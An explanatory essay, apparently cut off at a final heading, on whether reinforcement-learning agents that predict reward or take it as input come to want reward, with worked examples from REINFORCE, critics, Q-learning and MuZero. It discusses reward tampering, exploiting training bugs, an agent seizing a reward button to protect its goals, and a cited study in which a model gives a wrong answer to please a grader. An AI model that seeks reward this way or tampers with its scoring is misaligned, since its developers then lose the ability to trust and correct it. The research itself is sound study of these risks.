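# Agents that predict reward or take it as an input, and whether reward becomes their goal

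## What does the objection claim, and which agents does it leave out?

Reinforcement learning is a method for training computer programs to act. The program tries something, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Researchers have used the method to build game-playing programs and robot controllers, and AI companies now use it in the later stages of training large language models. The name "reward" has encouraged the prediction that a capable enough program trained this way will come to want reward for its own sake and will get it any way it can, including by interfering with the scoring.

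The best-known objection to that forecast comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training uses reward to adjust the agent, so the agent has no particular reason to end up wanting it. His reasoning applies less well to agents that learn to predict reward, agents that search for actions with high predicted reward, and agents that take a desired amount of reward as an instruction.

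### The training loop

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the loop in its general form. An agent receives an observation from its environment and chooses an action; the environment changes in response and yields the next observation. The *policy* is the part of the agent that maps what it observes to its choice of action. At each step the training process also receives a number, the *reward signal*. The term covers the number as recorded, whatever caused it: a faulty sensor that logs a 1 has produced a reward of 1. The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given step onward, often with later ones discounted:

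G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, and the quicker route has the higher return. A *value function* is a learned estimate of the expected return from a state, or from an action in a state.

Standard descriptions are imprecise about what receives the reward. Murphy describes one version of the loop in which the agent computes its own reward by comparing its state with an internal goal. In the Markov decision process, the usual formal model, the reward comes from the environment. In the simplest training programs, the reward goes to the code that updates the policy, not to the policy itself.

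### One update, worked through

Policy-gradient methods adjust the numerical weights of the policy directly. After the agent has acted, the training code changes the weights by

learning rate × return × gradient of log π(action | observation)

where π(action | observation) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. The gradient is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more probable in that situation. The return only multiplies the step.

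For example, a policy might have a single weight w and go right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)), otherwise left. At w = 0 it goes right half the time. If it goes right once and the return is 1, the gradient is 0.5, so a learning rate of 1 raises the weight to 0.5 and the probability of going right to 62 per cent. A return of 2 would have raised the probability to 73 per cent, a return of 0 would have left it at 50, and a return of −1 would have lowered it to 38.

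The formula that picks the action contains w but no reward term. After the update, the only trace of the return is the new value of w. That value isn't enough to work out what the return was, since a return of 0.5 with a learning rate of 2 leads to exactly the same weight.

*Models Don’t “Get Reward”* (2022), an essay that restates part of Turner's argument, makes the point with dogs. People tend to picture a trainer who hands out biscuits to a dog that likes biscuits. The essay's own picture is closer to breeding: ask a hundred dogs to sit, breed from those that do and kill the rest, and in the end there are dogs that sit on command although no dog has ever had a biscuit. (Gradient methods alter one network little by little and do not choose among a hundred, but the point about the biscuit survives.)

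Practitioners still write as if models in training were trying to get reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training language models by reinforcement, states that reinforcement learning "maximizes reward". It describes a model that cannot yet solve a set of problems but can still earn points by putting a number in a box. The model "will chase" the points for the box, and its answers stay wrong. The update rule explains the same result without assuming that the model seeks points. Boxed answers occurred and had a positive return, so they became more common. Correct answers hardly ever occurred, so the update had almost nothing to strengthen. "Maximizes reward" can describe a training procedure that looks for high-return weights, or an agent that acts in order to get reward, and Turner objects to moving from the first meaning to the second.

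### Turner's argument

Turner starts from credit assignment, the step that works out which parts of the agent's processing led to a reward and makes them more likely to run again. His example is a person who goes for pizza with friends. The reward strengthens thoughts that led to the first bite, such as that the pizza shop is nearby and that it would be fun to see the friends. Similarly, if a trainer presses a reward button as a robot puts trash in a can, this strengthens the robot's routines for recognising and grasping trash. In November 2022 Turner corrected the claim that reward in general reinforces the computations that came before it. He wrote instead that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and so shapes the agent's habits of thought.

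Thoughts about reward do not appear automatically in this process, which can strengthen them only if they are already there. Turner says that if the diner had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment would correctly find that thought among the causes and strengthen it. Enough repetitions could produce someone who acts for the sake of reward. Why would a young agent not think that tidying up leads to reward? Turner replies that an agent in a blue room might as well think that tidying up leads to blue walls.

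The argument relies heavily on that reply, which is also the one most open to challenge from agents that predict reward or take it as an input. Training an agent to predict reward gives it a reason to represent reward that doesn't apply to the colour of the walls. Turner conceded in 2025 that language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins.

Training favours agents that collect the most reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't mean it must favour agents that want reward in the long run, because it favours anything that reliably accompanies reward just as strongly. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. The toy policy supports this. Suppose it has two weights, one that applies when the coin is on the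 right and one that applies when the level ends on the right, and it is trained only in levels where both are true. The two weights have the same gradient, so every update changes them by the same amount, and no amount of training will favour the coin.

*Models Don’t “Get Reward”* recounts an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues found the problem in a real network. They trained an agent on the video game CoinRun with the coin always on the right. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent kept running right.

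However, if selection gives an agent that wants reward no advantage over one that wants the task done, it also gives the second agent no advantage over the first. The selection argument also holds only while reward and task coincide. If a bug in the training environment gives reward without the task being done, selection favours any agent that exploits the bug.

Turner also cites evolution, which selected organisms for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success at passing on genes, including through relatives) but did not produce organisms that try to maximise it. This counterexample disproves the rule that selecting for X always yields an agent that optimises X, but it doesn't show how often the rule fails. The comparison also leaves these designs out, because evolution never gave an animal an estimate of its own genetic fitness and then corrected that estimate against the true figure,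 whereas training does the equivalent with a value function, which estimates return.

The argument also covers agents that can foresee the effects of their own training. An agent that wants the trash put away and understands the reward button can work out that pressing it would strengthen button-pressing and make its future self care less about trash. That outcome is bad by its present goals, so it leaves the button alone, and agents with most other goals would reason the same way. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner contributed to the essay, notes that such an agent would probably still want control of the button to stop others from changing its goals, but it would then be seeking power rather than reward. An agent can protect its goal this way only once it has both the goal and the foresight to defend it. Because an agent might stumble on the button early in training and learn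 to press it, Turner proposes keeping the button out of reach until the agent can model what pressing it does.

A defender of the forecast might also cite theorems that certain algorithms must, under some conditions, arrive at the policy with the highest return. Turner's example is value iteration, which spreads the value of a highly rewarding state back through every state that leads to it. A person who learned this way would cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. Turner thinks the conditions can't realistically be met, since an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. This argument defeats the guarantee, but it is less reassuring about an agent with a learned model of the world, which can predict a high reward from the drug without ever having tried it. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by construction, would seize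 its reward channel, but he doubts that real training leads towards anything like it.

Turner's conclusion is milder than his title. He expects capable agents to have some secondary, weaker values around reward, and he does not rule out agents that value it strongly, since some people seem to. Olli Järviniemi, in a review printed under the essay, agrees that reward is not an agent's goal by definition, but also thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely. These two positions are compatible, because the argument only rules out concluding that an agent wants reward from the mere fact that it was trained on reward.

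### The definition and the scope note

Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. In his example, the agent would rather get the reward without eating the pizza than eat the pizza without getting the reward. The definition doesn't specify how the agent makes its choices. Turner states that an agent can qualify without explicitly representing reward or searching for it. A robot that reflexively presses whatever button gives reward would count, provided it reliably pressed the button instead of doing the task when the two conflicted.

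An agent can therefore be a reward optimizer without representing reward. Representing reward could still be enough to make an agent a reward optimizer, or could at least make that more likely. Most of the conclusions about predictive and reward-conditioned agents depend on whether either is true.

On 18 September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, giving REINFORCE and PPO as examples. Model-free methods don't use a model of what actions lead to. REINFORCE is essentially the update worked through above. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a widely used successor that limits how far each update can move the policy. It normally trains a value function alongside the policy.

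The note leaves out a good deal:

- Q-learning is model-free but not a policy-gradient method. In Murphy's account it learns a value for each action in each state and takes the action with the highest one, so an estimate of return picks every move.
- Model-based agents learn how the environment responds, and in Murphy's description what reward to expect as well, and then use what they have learned for planning or for training.
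- Some policies receive a target return as an input and learn by imitating recorded behaviour that achieved it.

Other agents are borderline cases. A policy that takes its own past rewards as input can learn by a policy-gradient method, so the note's wording covers it even though it observes reward. Turner thinks the key lessons also apply outside the note's scope, to model-based designs, including tree search over a learned evaluation, but he allows that the set-up will substantially affect which values an agent acquires.

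### Four questions for any design

"The agent uses reward" can mean several things, and they differ in what they imply about goals. Four questions separate them.

1. Is reward an input or a prediction? A policy may receive a number from outside, or a network may produce an estimate of one.
2. Does the agent use it while acting, or does only the training code use it? A value function that the developers discard after training can affect later behaviour only through the weights it helped to shape.
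3. Does the agent maximise the quantity or match it? An agent that looks for the highest predicted return differs from one told to produce a return of 50, for which 80 would be a miss.
4. Does the quantity stand for the signal or for whatever earned it? A predictor trained on tidy rooms may have learned that the log will show a 1, or that the room is tidy.

A REINFORCE agent neither takes reward as an input nor predicts it. Reward is used only in training, so the agent has no reward input or prediction to maximise or match, and none whose meaning could be in doubt.

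The fourth question matters most for *tampering*, which means raising the reward signal by interfering with how it is produced or recorded. Suppose an agent chooses plans using a number that its designers call predicted reward, but that in fact measures how tidy the rooms will be. Corrupting the reward log would not make the rooms tidier, so it would not raise the number.

### Pulling reward and task apart

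Good behaviour in training cannot show what an agent's goal is, because completing the task also earns the reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that an aligned policy and a reward-seeking one can look identical as long as a grader, the system that scores a model's output, is in use. A decisive test has to make the agent choose between getting the reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting the reward, a choice that ordinary training rarely offers.

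CoinRun does not quite do this. Moving the coin separated it from the right-hand end of the level, but the reward stayed with the coin, so an agent that ran right missed both. An agent that pursued reward, but thought reward came from the right-hand end, would also have run right, so the result does not show that the agent did not care about reward.

Experimenters therefore need some control over what the agent believes will be rewarded, and the easiest way to get it is to tell the agent. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which a partly trained OpenAI model receives a request for a random odd number, along with a stray block of metadata describing a grader that rewards even ones. The model answers 4. This is the choice Turner's definition describes, though one example does not show that the model makes it reliably. Models may also distrust claims in a prompt, so Højmark and colleagues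 instil the belief by training two copies of a model further on invented documents. One copy's documents say that graders reward a certain coding style while the user or the developer prefers the opposite, and the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy then writes in the style its documents say graders reward, the belief about reward is influencing the choice.

This measure is broader than Turner's definition. Either coding style can complete the task, so the model gives up someone's preference, not the task. The measure also counts both models that value approval for its own sake and models that please the grader for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. And a model could follow the grader's taste in every case but never be willing to overwrite the score.

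## Does a learned critic bring reward into the part of the agent that acts?

PPO, one of the two methods named in Turner's scope note, normally trains both a *critic*, which predicts return, and an *actor*, the policy that the critic helps to train. So the objection already covers some agents that estimate future reward. The important difference between agents is how that estimate connects to the choice of action. Some developers keep the critic in a separate network and drop it after training. Others let the critic and the actor share most of their layers, which leaves features learned from reward inside the network that acts. Q-learning has no actor, so the agent chooses actions directly from the predicted returns.

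### One temporal-difference update

A critic could wait until a game ends and then compare its estimate with the return that followed. Temporal-difference learning corrects the estimate after every step instead, and uses the critic's next estimate as a stand-in for the rewards still to come. Write V(s) for the estimated return from state s. If a step yields reward r and leads to state s′, the *temporal-difference error* is

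δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose V(s) is 4, the reward is 1, V(s′) is 5 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The reward plus the discounted estimate for s′ is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The critic had predicted 4, so the error is 1.5.

The critic moves its estimate part of the way towards 5.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, V(s) rises from 4 to 4.15. The actor's update is the policy-gradient formula with δ in place of the return. For the one-weight policy that starts out going right half the time, with a learning rate of 1, an error δ of 1.5 after a move to the right raises the weight from 0 to 0.75 and the probability of going right to 68 per cent.

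The actor's update therefore depends on how the step compared with the critic's prediction, and the reward is only one part of that comparison. With the same reward of 1, a V(s) of 5.5 would have given an error of 0 and left the policy unchanged, while a V(s) of 7 would have given an error of −1.5 and cut the probability of going right to 32 per cent.

The critic builds up a lasting record of where reward tends to follow. For example, a corridor might have a coin worth 10 at the end, with all estimates starting at 0, a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9. After one run, the estimate for the last position before the coin is 5. On the second run, the position before that one gets a target of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25, although no reward ever arrives there. Further runs raise the estimates for positions progressively nearer the entrance. A neural network ties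 these estimates to whatever features distinguish the positions, which might be the coin or the wall behind it, rather than storing a separate number for each position.

Practical systems combine the errors from several steps into an *advantage*, an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the critic expected. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula that PPO's actor maximises. The formula contains the advantage, a limit on how far the policy can profitably move in one round, and a bonus for keeping actions varied, but no separate term for reward.

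### A critic in its own network

When the critic has its own network, the advantage is the only thing that passes from it to the actor. Once training stops, the program needs only the actor to choose actions, and developers can delete the critic without changing a single move. (The same holds for the critics that some developers use when they train language models.)

Garcin and colleagues examined what actor and critic networks end up encoding. They trained PPO and two related algorithms on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels that includes CoinRun. Each algorithm ran once with shared layers and once with separate networks. At the end of training the researchers took the features that each network computed from the screen and estimated their mutual information with several other quantities, that is, how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about each of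 them. One of these quantities was the discounted reward that the agent actually went on to collect. For PPO, they report the following changes relative to the shared network:

| What the features reveal | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return that follows | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two successive observations | +23% | −48% |
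| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The actor's features became more informative about actions and much less informative about how one moment leads to the next, while the critic's features changed in the opposite direction on both. Garcin and colleagues explain the split with an imaginary assembly line on which an agent accepts or rejects each part. A correct decision earns more than a mistake, and accepting a defective part ends the episode. The right action depends only on whether the current part is defective, so an ideal actor could reduce the whole picture to accept or reject. An ideal critic has to encode how many parts are left, because the return depends on that number. An actor that received only the critic's encoding could not tell good parts from bad ones, so its best policy would be to reject everything, which keeps the episode going.

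The example shows that an agent can act perfectly without representing return, which makes one figure in the table surprising. The separate actor was never trained to predict return, yet its features carried 37 per cent more information about return than the shared network's did. Garcin and colleagues considered whether training with the advantage might have led the actor to extract this information, or whether the critic's influence might have led the agent into situations where the screen holds more of it.

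To tell these apart, they measured what share of the information on the screen reached the actor's features. It was 89 per cent with shared layers and 90 per cent with separate networks, which is well within the error. But the screens seen by the agent with separate networks had become more informative about return. For PPO, the evidence therefore favours the second explanation, that the critic changed where the agent went and the actor's features captured the information on the screens there. The researchers add that this bias in data collection generally lowered performance.

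Information about return in a network's features is weak evidence that the agent has reward as its goal. Seeing the coin close by on the screen helps predict future return, so a network that tracks the coin will carry information about return whether or not it was trained to predict reward. The measurements also show only what someone could read off the features, not whether the actor's choices depend on that information.

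### Shared layers and what they give the actor

In many agents the critic and the actor are two outputs of one network. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) describes a typical case, in which a network with a memory turns the screen and some other inputs into 256 numbers. One weighted sum of these numbers gives the predicted return, and other weighted sums give the scores of the possible actions. Training on errors in the predicted return changes the layers that both outputs share. Developers can remove the output for predicted return after training, but the features it shaped remain in the shared layers.

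In the comments under *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, one commenter noted that the essay describes only the simplest policy-gradient methods, and that in actor-critic methods a part of the agent learns directly from reward. Sam Ringer, who wrote the essay, replied that this makes no difference to the policy network in PPO, which still only observes and acts. The training code uses the advantage later, when it updates the weights. Another commenter answered that the actor and critic commonly share weights, so the critic's errors also reach the actor's layers, and for practical purposes the actor gets "all of the information it needs about the reward".

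This disagreement is partly over words. As noted in another comment in the thread, "the model" can mean the policy function alone or the policy together with the algorithm that trains it, and the second does receive reward. The rest is a real disagreement, and each side describes a different design. Ringer's reply applies when the critic has its own network, because nothing trained to predict reward then remains in the actor. The comment about weights applies when the actor and critic share layers, because learning to predict return then shapes the features the actor relies on.

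The actor may still lack something it needs to pursue reward. V(s) is a single number for the whole situation, so it has the same value whether the agent is about to go left or right and can't rank the two. An actor turns its action scores into probabilities by comparing them with one another, so a feature for "high return from here" could add 3 to every score without changing the probabilities. To act for the sake of predicted return, the network would also need some estimate of how each action affects that return, which training might produce. One commenter expects that larger networks will increasingly form a feature that closely tracks reward and learn to maximise it, and that reinforcement learning makes this particularly likely. The comment offers no experiment in support.

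Training can give the actor information about return without changing its behaviour much. Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), one of the algorithms that Garcin and colleagues tested, periodically trains the actor's own features to predict return, even when the critic has a separate network. The same step penalises any change in the action probabilities, so the actor's behaviour stays roughly the same. The researchers found that this kind of training improved performance when it used large and varied batches of experience, and they attribute the gain to information about return that holds across levels. Features that help to predict return can make good actions easier to learn later.

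Jaderberg and colleagues had used this effect deliberately. Their agent, UNREAL, was also trained to predict, from three recent frames, whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. The predictor shared its visual layers with the policy, but the agent never used the predictions to choose actions. Jaderberg and colleagues state that the predictor served only to shape the features in those layers, so they could show it rewarding and unrewarding moments equally often without biasing the policy or the value function. On 13 levels of a three-dimensional game, UNREAL averaged 87 per cent of an expert human's score, against 54 per cent for the same agent without the additions. Reward prediction accounts for only part of the improvement, because UNREAL also had extra training of the value function and practice at changing what appears on the screen.

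### When the actor and the critic disagree

One can test whether an actor follows its critic by putting the agent in a situation where the two favor different actions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did this in early work for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using the CoinRun agent that kept running to the right when they moved the coin. They trained it with PPO on 100,000 levels, each with the coin against a wall at the right end. The actor and critic shared visual layers, as in the design that the comment about weights describes.

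The researchers first examined the critic by collecting its estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Although the critic had learned from a reward that came only from the coin, it had learned to recognise the place where the coin used to be.

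In the next test, the agent could pass through the end wall. An actor that followed the critic would have stopped at the wall, where predicted return was highest, or gone back to it after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time, even though predicted return fell once it was past the wall. So the actor and critic, two outputs of one network trained on the same rewards, had generalised differently.

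This is direct evidence against the idea that shared layers are enough to make an actor pursue what its critic predicts. But it comes from one game and from small networks with no memory, and the agent never had a chance to walk through a wall during training, so the actor had no reason to learn to stop there. The researchers had also frozen the weights, so the critic could no longer change the actor's habits. If learning had continued, the first steps away from the wall would have produced negative errors and pushed the actor back towards it, until the missing coin lowered the critic's estimate too.

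Like the original CoinRun test, this one can't show whether the agent cared about reward. Langosco and colleagues conclude that an agent could pursue the wrong thing even if its critic had learned the true value function, because the actor can generalise differently from the critic.

### Acting on the prediction itself

Q-learning removes this gap between prediction and action. It learns a number Q(s, a) for each action a in state s, namely the return to expect after taking that action and the best available ones from then on. The error has the same form as before:

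δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum runs over the actions available in the next state. Apart from occasional random moves to explore, the agent takes the action with the highest Q.

Say a cleaning robot in a hallway has a Q of 4 for the left-hand room and 3 for the right-hand room. It goes left and gets no reward, and the best Q in the room it enters is 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the error is 1.8 − 4 = −2.2. A learning rate of 0.5 lowers the Q for going left to 2.9. The next time the robot is in the hallway, it goes right because 3 is more than 2.9, without any change to a separate policy.

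The difference from an actor-critic agent shows up clearly if someone tampers with the prediction after training. Start again from 4 and 3, freeze the weights, and add 2 to the output for going right. The robot now goes right. Add 2 to the output of an actor-critic agent's critic and its behaviour stays exactly the same, whether or not the two share layers. (Adding 2 to both of the robot's Q values would change nothing either. Only the ranking of the actions affects what it does, so the size of the predicted return matters only by comparison.)

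A prediction also changes how an agent responds when reward stops. Suppose tidying a room has always earned a reward of 4 and now earns nothing. Under plain REINFORCE, a return of 0 produces an update of 0, so the agent goes on tidying until it happens to try something that is rewarded. With a critic that still predicts 4, an unrewarded episode that ends after tidying produces an error of −4, and the actor becomes less likely to tidy. In Q-learning, with a learning rate of 0.5, one such episode lowers the Q-value of tidying from 4 to 2, and the agent switches to any alternative with a Q-value of 3. Agents that predict return can thus abandon a task because reward is missing, which looks more like working for reward than anything REINFORCE does. But they do so only while they are still learning, and with frozen weights all three agents go on tidying.

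Ringer doubts that even Q-learning makes reward the agent's aim. In his view, such systems work with the output of a value network, which training has made correlate with reward but which isn't the reward itself. This is true of Q-learning, but also of anything that tries to obtain future reward, because an agent can only go by an estimate of reward that hasn't happened yet. His point has more force as a question about what the estimate tracks when reward is separated from the things that usually accompany it. A Q-learning agent whose estimates peaked at the end wall, as the CoinRun critic's did, would have acted on predicted return at every step, stopped at the wall and received no reward.

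Choosing actions by Q also doesn't settle whether an agent is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Suppose the robot has a button that gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. If it has never pressed the button, its Q for pressing is only the network's estimate based on similar situations, which may well be low. If that Q were 0, a single press would raise it to 5 at the same learning rate. This is higher than the 4 for tidying, so the robot would press again next time. A REINFORCE agent would also become more likely to press after being rewarded for it once. In both cases the habit comes from having tried the button, and the robot doesn't need to understand where its rewards come from.

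People may combine the two ways of acting. *Human preferences as RL critic values*, an essay on brain-like AI, proposes that human values are largely the outputs of a critic in the brain, and that an artificial critic would give developers a convenient place to read and edit a system's goals. A commenter objected that his reward circuitry would respond strongly if he took heroin, yet he neither wants it nor plans to get it. He argued that this attitude is stored in the actor, which was trained by his life so far and has never experienced heroin, so someone who looked only at the critic would get his values wrong. The actor he describes acts on what it learned in training, like the one in CoinRun.

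The essay's author granted that people can act out of habit without involving the critic. But he replied that when people imagine an outcome before acting, the critic estimates how good it would be. Someone who foresees withdrawal and a life of stealing for the next dose turns heroin down because the critic rates those consequences very badly, while someone who doesn't think of them has only the prediction that the drug will feel wonderful. On this account, the critic's estimate is used directly in the decision, and the choice depends on which outcomes the person considers, as it does for a machine that searches ahead with a value function.

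## How does an agent plan with predicted reward?

A planning agent does more computation before each move than a Q-learning agent. It uses a learned model to predict where several actions in a row would lead and what reward they would bring, then chooses based on those predictions. The standard example is MuZero, a program that DeepMind researchers built to play board games and Atari video games. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) reported in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. It also beat the leading model-free agent on 42 of 57 Atari games.

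### MuZero's three functions

MuZero's network has three parts, which the developers train together.

- The *representation function* turns recent observations into a set of numbers called the hidden state, s⁰. In Atari, the observations are the last 32 screens and the actions that led to them.
- The *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and a candidate action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. For a first action a¹ it returns r¹ and s¹.
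- The *prediction function* takes a hidden state and returns a value, which estimates the return from there, and a *policy prior*, which gives each action a probability. The prior is the network's first guess at good actions.

The dynamics function can run on its own output, so MuZero can look ten moves ahead by applying it ten times, without observing another screen. MuZero predicts reward but doesn't receive past rewards as input, though many Atari games display the score.

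### Searching the tree

Before each move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible futures through repeated simulations. A simulation starts from the current hidden state and follows promising actions down the tree until it comes to one that the search has not tried from that point. There the program applies the dynamics function once, to get a reward and a new hidden state, and the prediction function once, to get a value and a prior. It then passes the result back up the path. For a path of l actions, the estimate for the first action is

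G = r¹ + γr² + … + γ^(l−1) r^l + γ^l v^l

where every r is a predicted reward and v^l is the value of the state at the end of the path. The program averages G with the results of earlier simulations that began with the same action. The average is Q(s, a), the search's estimate of the return from action a in state s.

At each node on the way down, the search takes the action with the highest score:

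Q(s, a) + P(s, a) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(s, a)) × c

Here P(s, a) is the prior for the action, N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have taken it, and the total covers all actions from that node. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly. The program first rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest estimates in the tree, so that the two parts of the score are comparable whether a game awards points in ones or in thousands. The Q part favours actions with a high predicted return. The other part is a bonus that is larger for actions with a higher prior and shrinks with each visit to the action.

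### A small tree

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent can choose A or B. For A, the model predicts a reward of 1 and a next state with a value of 5, for a total of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. For B, it predicts no reward and a next state with a value of 7, for a total of 0 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. The agent therefore chooses B, even though A has the higher immediate reward.

The agent has never tried C, and the prior gives C a probability of 0.01, against 0.60 for A and 0.39 for B. The search starts untried actions with a Q of 0. Once it has tried A and B, the rescaled estimates are 1 for B, 0.87 for A and 0 for C. If the first simulation picks A, which has the highest prior, and searching deeper doesn't change any of the estimates, 50 simulations end with 29 visits to B, 21 to A and none to C.

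This is because C's bonus is too small. After 50 simulations it is 0.01 × √50 × 1.25, or about 0.09, while B's score is above 1. After 800 simulations the bonus is still only 0.36, and C would not get its first visit until nearly 5,000 simulations.

The reward that the model would predict for C has no effect on this wait, because the program calculates that prediction only when a simulation reaches C. C could be a button for which the dynamics function would predict a reward of 50, and the search would still pass it over. With a prior of 0.1 things would go differently. C would get its first visit within 100 simulations, the prediction of 50 would replace the 0, and most of the remaining simulations would go to C. (When MuZero trains on board games, random noise in the priors at the top of the tree gives neglected actions a better chance.) The prior also has a protective effect, since it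 steers the search towards actions for which the learned model is more accurate, as He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found in *What model does MuZero learn?*

MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. It then chooses an action with probability proportional to N^(1/T), where N is the action's visit count and T is a setting called the temperature. It does not use Q directly for this choice. At T = 1, the agent in the example picks B 58 per cent of the time. The developers lower T during Atari training, and at the final setting of 0.25 the agent picks B 78 per cent of the time.

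### Where the predictions come from

To train the network, the program takes a stretch of recorded play and applies the representation function to the observations at its start. It then feeds the dynamics function the actions that the agent really took, for K = 5 steps, and compares the predictions along the way with what the record contains. The loss, the total error that training reduces, is

Σ [ ℓʳ(u, r) + ℓᵛ(z, v) + ℓᵖ(π, p) ] + a penalty on large weights

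with the sum running over the steps from 0 to K. Each ℓ measures the gap between a target and a prediction: u is the target for the predicted reward r, z for the value v, and π for the policy prior p.

The reward target u is the observed reward signal, including any errors in it.

The value target z combines recorded rewards with the search's estimate of what follows. In Atari, it is the sum of the discounted rewards from the next ten steps and the discounted value that the search found at the tenth. With two steps instead of ten, rewards of 0 and then 1, a search value of 6 and a discount factor of 0.9, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 6 = 5.76.

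The policy target π is the share of visits that each action received in the search. For the small tree, the targets would be 0.42 for A, 0.58 for B and 0 for C. Training on them shifts prior probability from A to B, so the next search starts with a better guess. It also lowers C's prior further, so an action that gets few or no visits in one search tends to get few in later ones.

In Atari, the policy and value targets depend on the agent's own estimates, but the reward target does not. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze repeats the search on old games with the latest network, which produces fresh policy and value targets but leaves the recorded rewards unchanged.

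All the errors are also used to train the representation function, so learning to predict reward shapes the hidden state from which the network computes its policy prior, much as training a critic shapes the layers it shares with an actor. However, MuZero also uses the predicted reward to calculate which move to select.

### What the hidden state has to contain

Nothing in the loss requires the hidden state to match the real state of the game, or even to hold enough information to redraw the screen. It only has to support correct predictions of reward, value and policy. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea an exact form. Their definition uses the Bellman update, which takes a policy π and any function v that assigns numbers to states, and looks one step ahead:

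T_π v(s) = expected value of [ r + γ v(s′) ]

A model is *value equivalent* to the environment, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if it produces the same updates as the environment for all of them.

Action B in the small tree leads to a state worth 7. A model in which B leads half the time to a state worth 6 and half the time to one worth 8 is wrong about what happens, but it gives the same update, 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. A different function might give the true state a value that isn't the average of the other two, and then the model's update would be wrong. So including more policies and functions leaves fewer models that give the right updates. Grimm and colleagues calculated how quickly the set of models shrinks when the rewards are already known. With 10 states and 2 actions, the transition probabilities can vary in 180 independent ways. Two independent policies and five independent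 functions reduce that to at most 100, and with ten functions only the true model remains.

In *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues relaxed the requirement so that a model only has to give each policy in a set its correct value function. Many different models can meet this condition even when the set includes every policy, and the best policy in any of them is also the best in the real environment. One such model of a grid with four rooms let the agent move diagonally, which the real grid forbids, but still gave every policy the right value. A model can also be wrong about any feature that never affects a policy's value, such as the background of an image.

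The way reward is produced can be a feature of this kind. Suppose a camera checks whether a room is tidy and a program logs a 1 if it is. If the log always matches the room's tidiness, whatever the robot does, the camera makes no difference to the value of any policy, and an adequate hidden state can leave it out. If the robot could raise the logged reward by covering the camera, a model that was correct for every policy would have to predict that effect, but it would not need to represent why it occurs.

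MuZero's training requires less than that. Using a simplified version of the loss, Grimm and colleagues showed that reducing it also reduces the value-equivalence error for a single policy, the one that generates the data. A robot that never covers the camera makes no training error if its model omits the camera. The researchers also tried adding a term for stored past policies, which slightly improved the median Atari score. But value equivalence describes only what a hidden state must support, and a large network may well encode more than that, including facts about how its reward is produced.

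### AlphaZero, with known rules and no reward until the end

AlphaZero searches in nearly the same way, but instead of a learned dynamics function it uses a simulator that its programmers supply with the rules. The simulator produces the next position, lists the legal moves and detects when the game has ended. The only reward is the result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, without discounting. In AlphaZero's version of the small tree, the rewards for A and B would both be 0, and each action would be worth as much as the position it leads to.

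When a line of search reaches checkmate, the simulator replaces the network's estimate with the true result. The search tree also contains only positions reachable by legal moves, so no plan in it can involve interfering with the record of who won. MuZero has neither safeguard, because it relies on its network even beyond the end of a game, and its tree contains whatever the network has learned to predict.

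In board games such as chess, though, MuZero plans with predicted value alone. No move earns a reward before the game ends, so Schrittwieser and colleagues drop the reward term from the loss and use the final result as the value target. In games such as those on the Atari, where points arrive along the way, MuZero also adds up the rewards it predicts for each step.

### Dreamer, which learns from predicted reward

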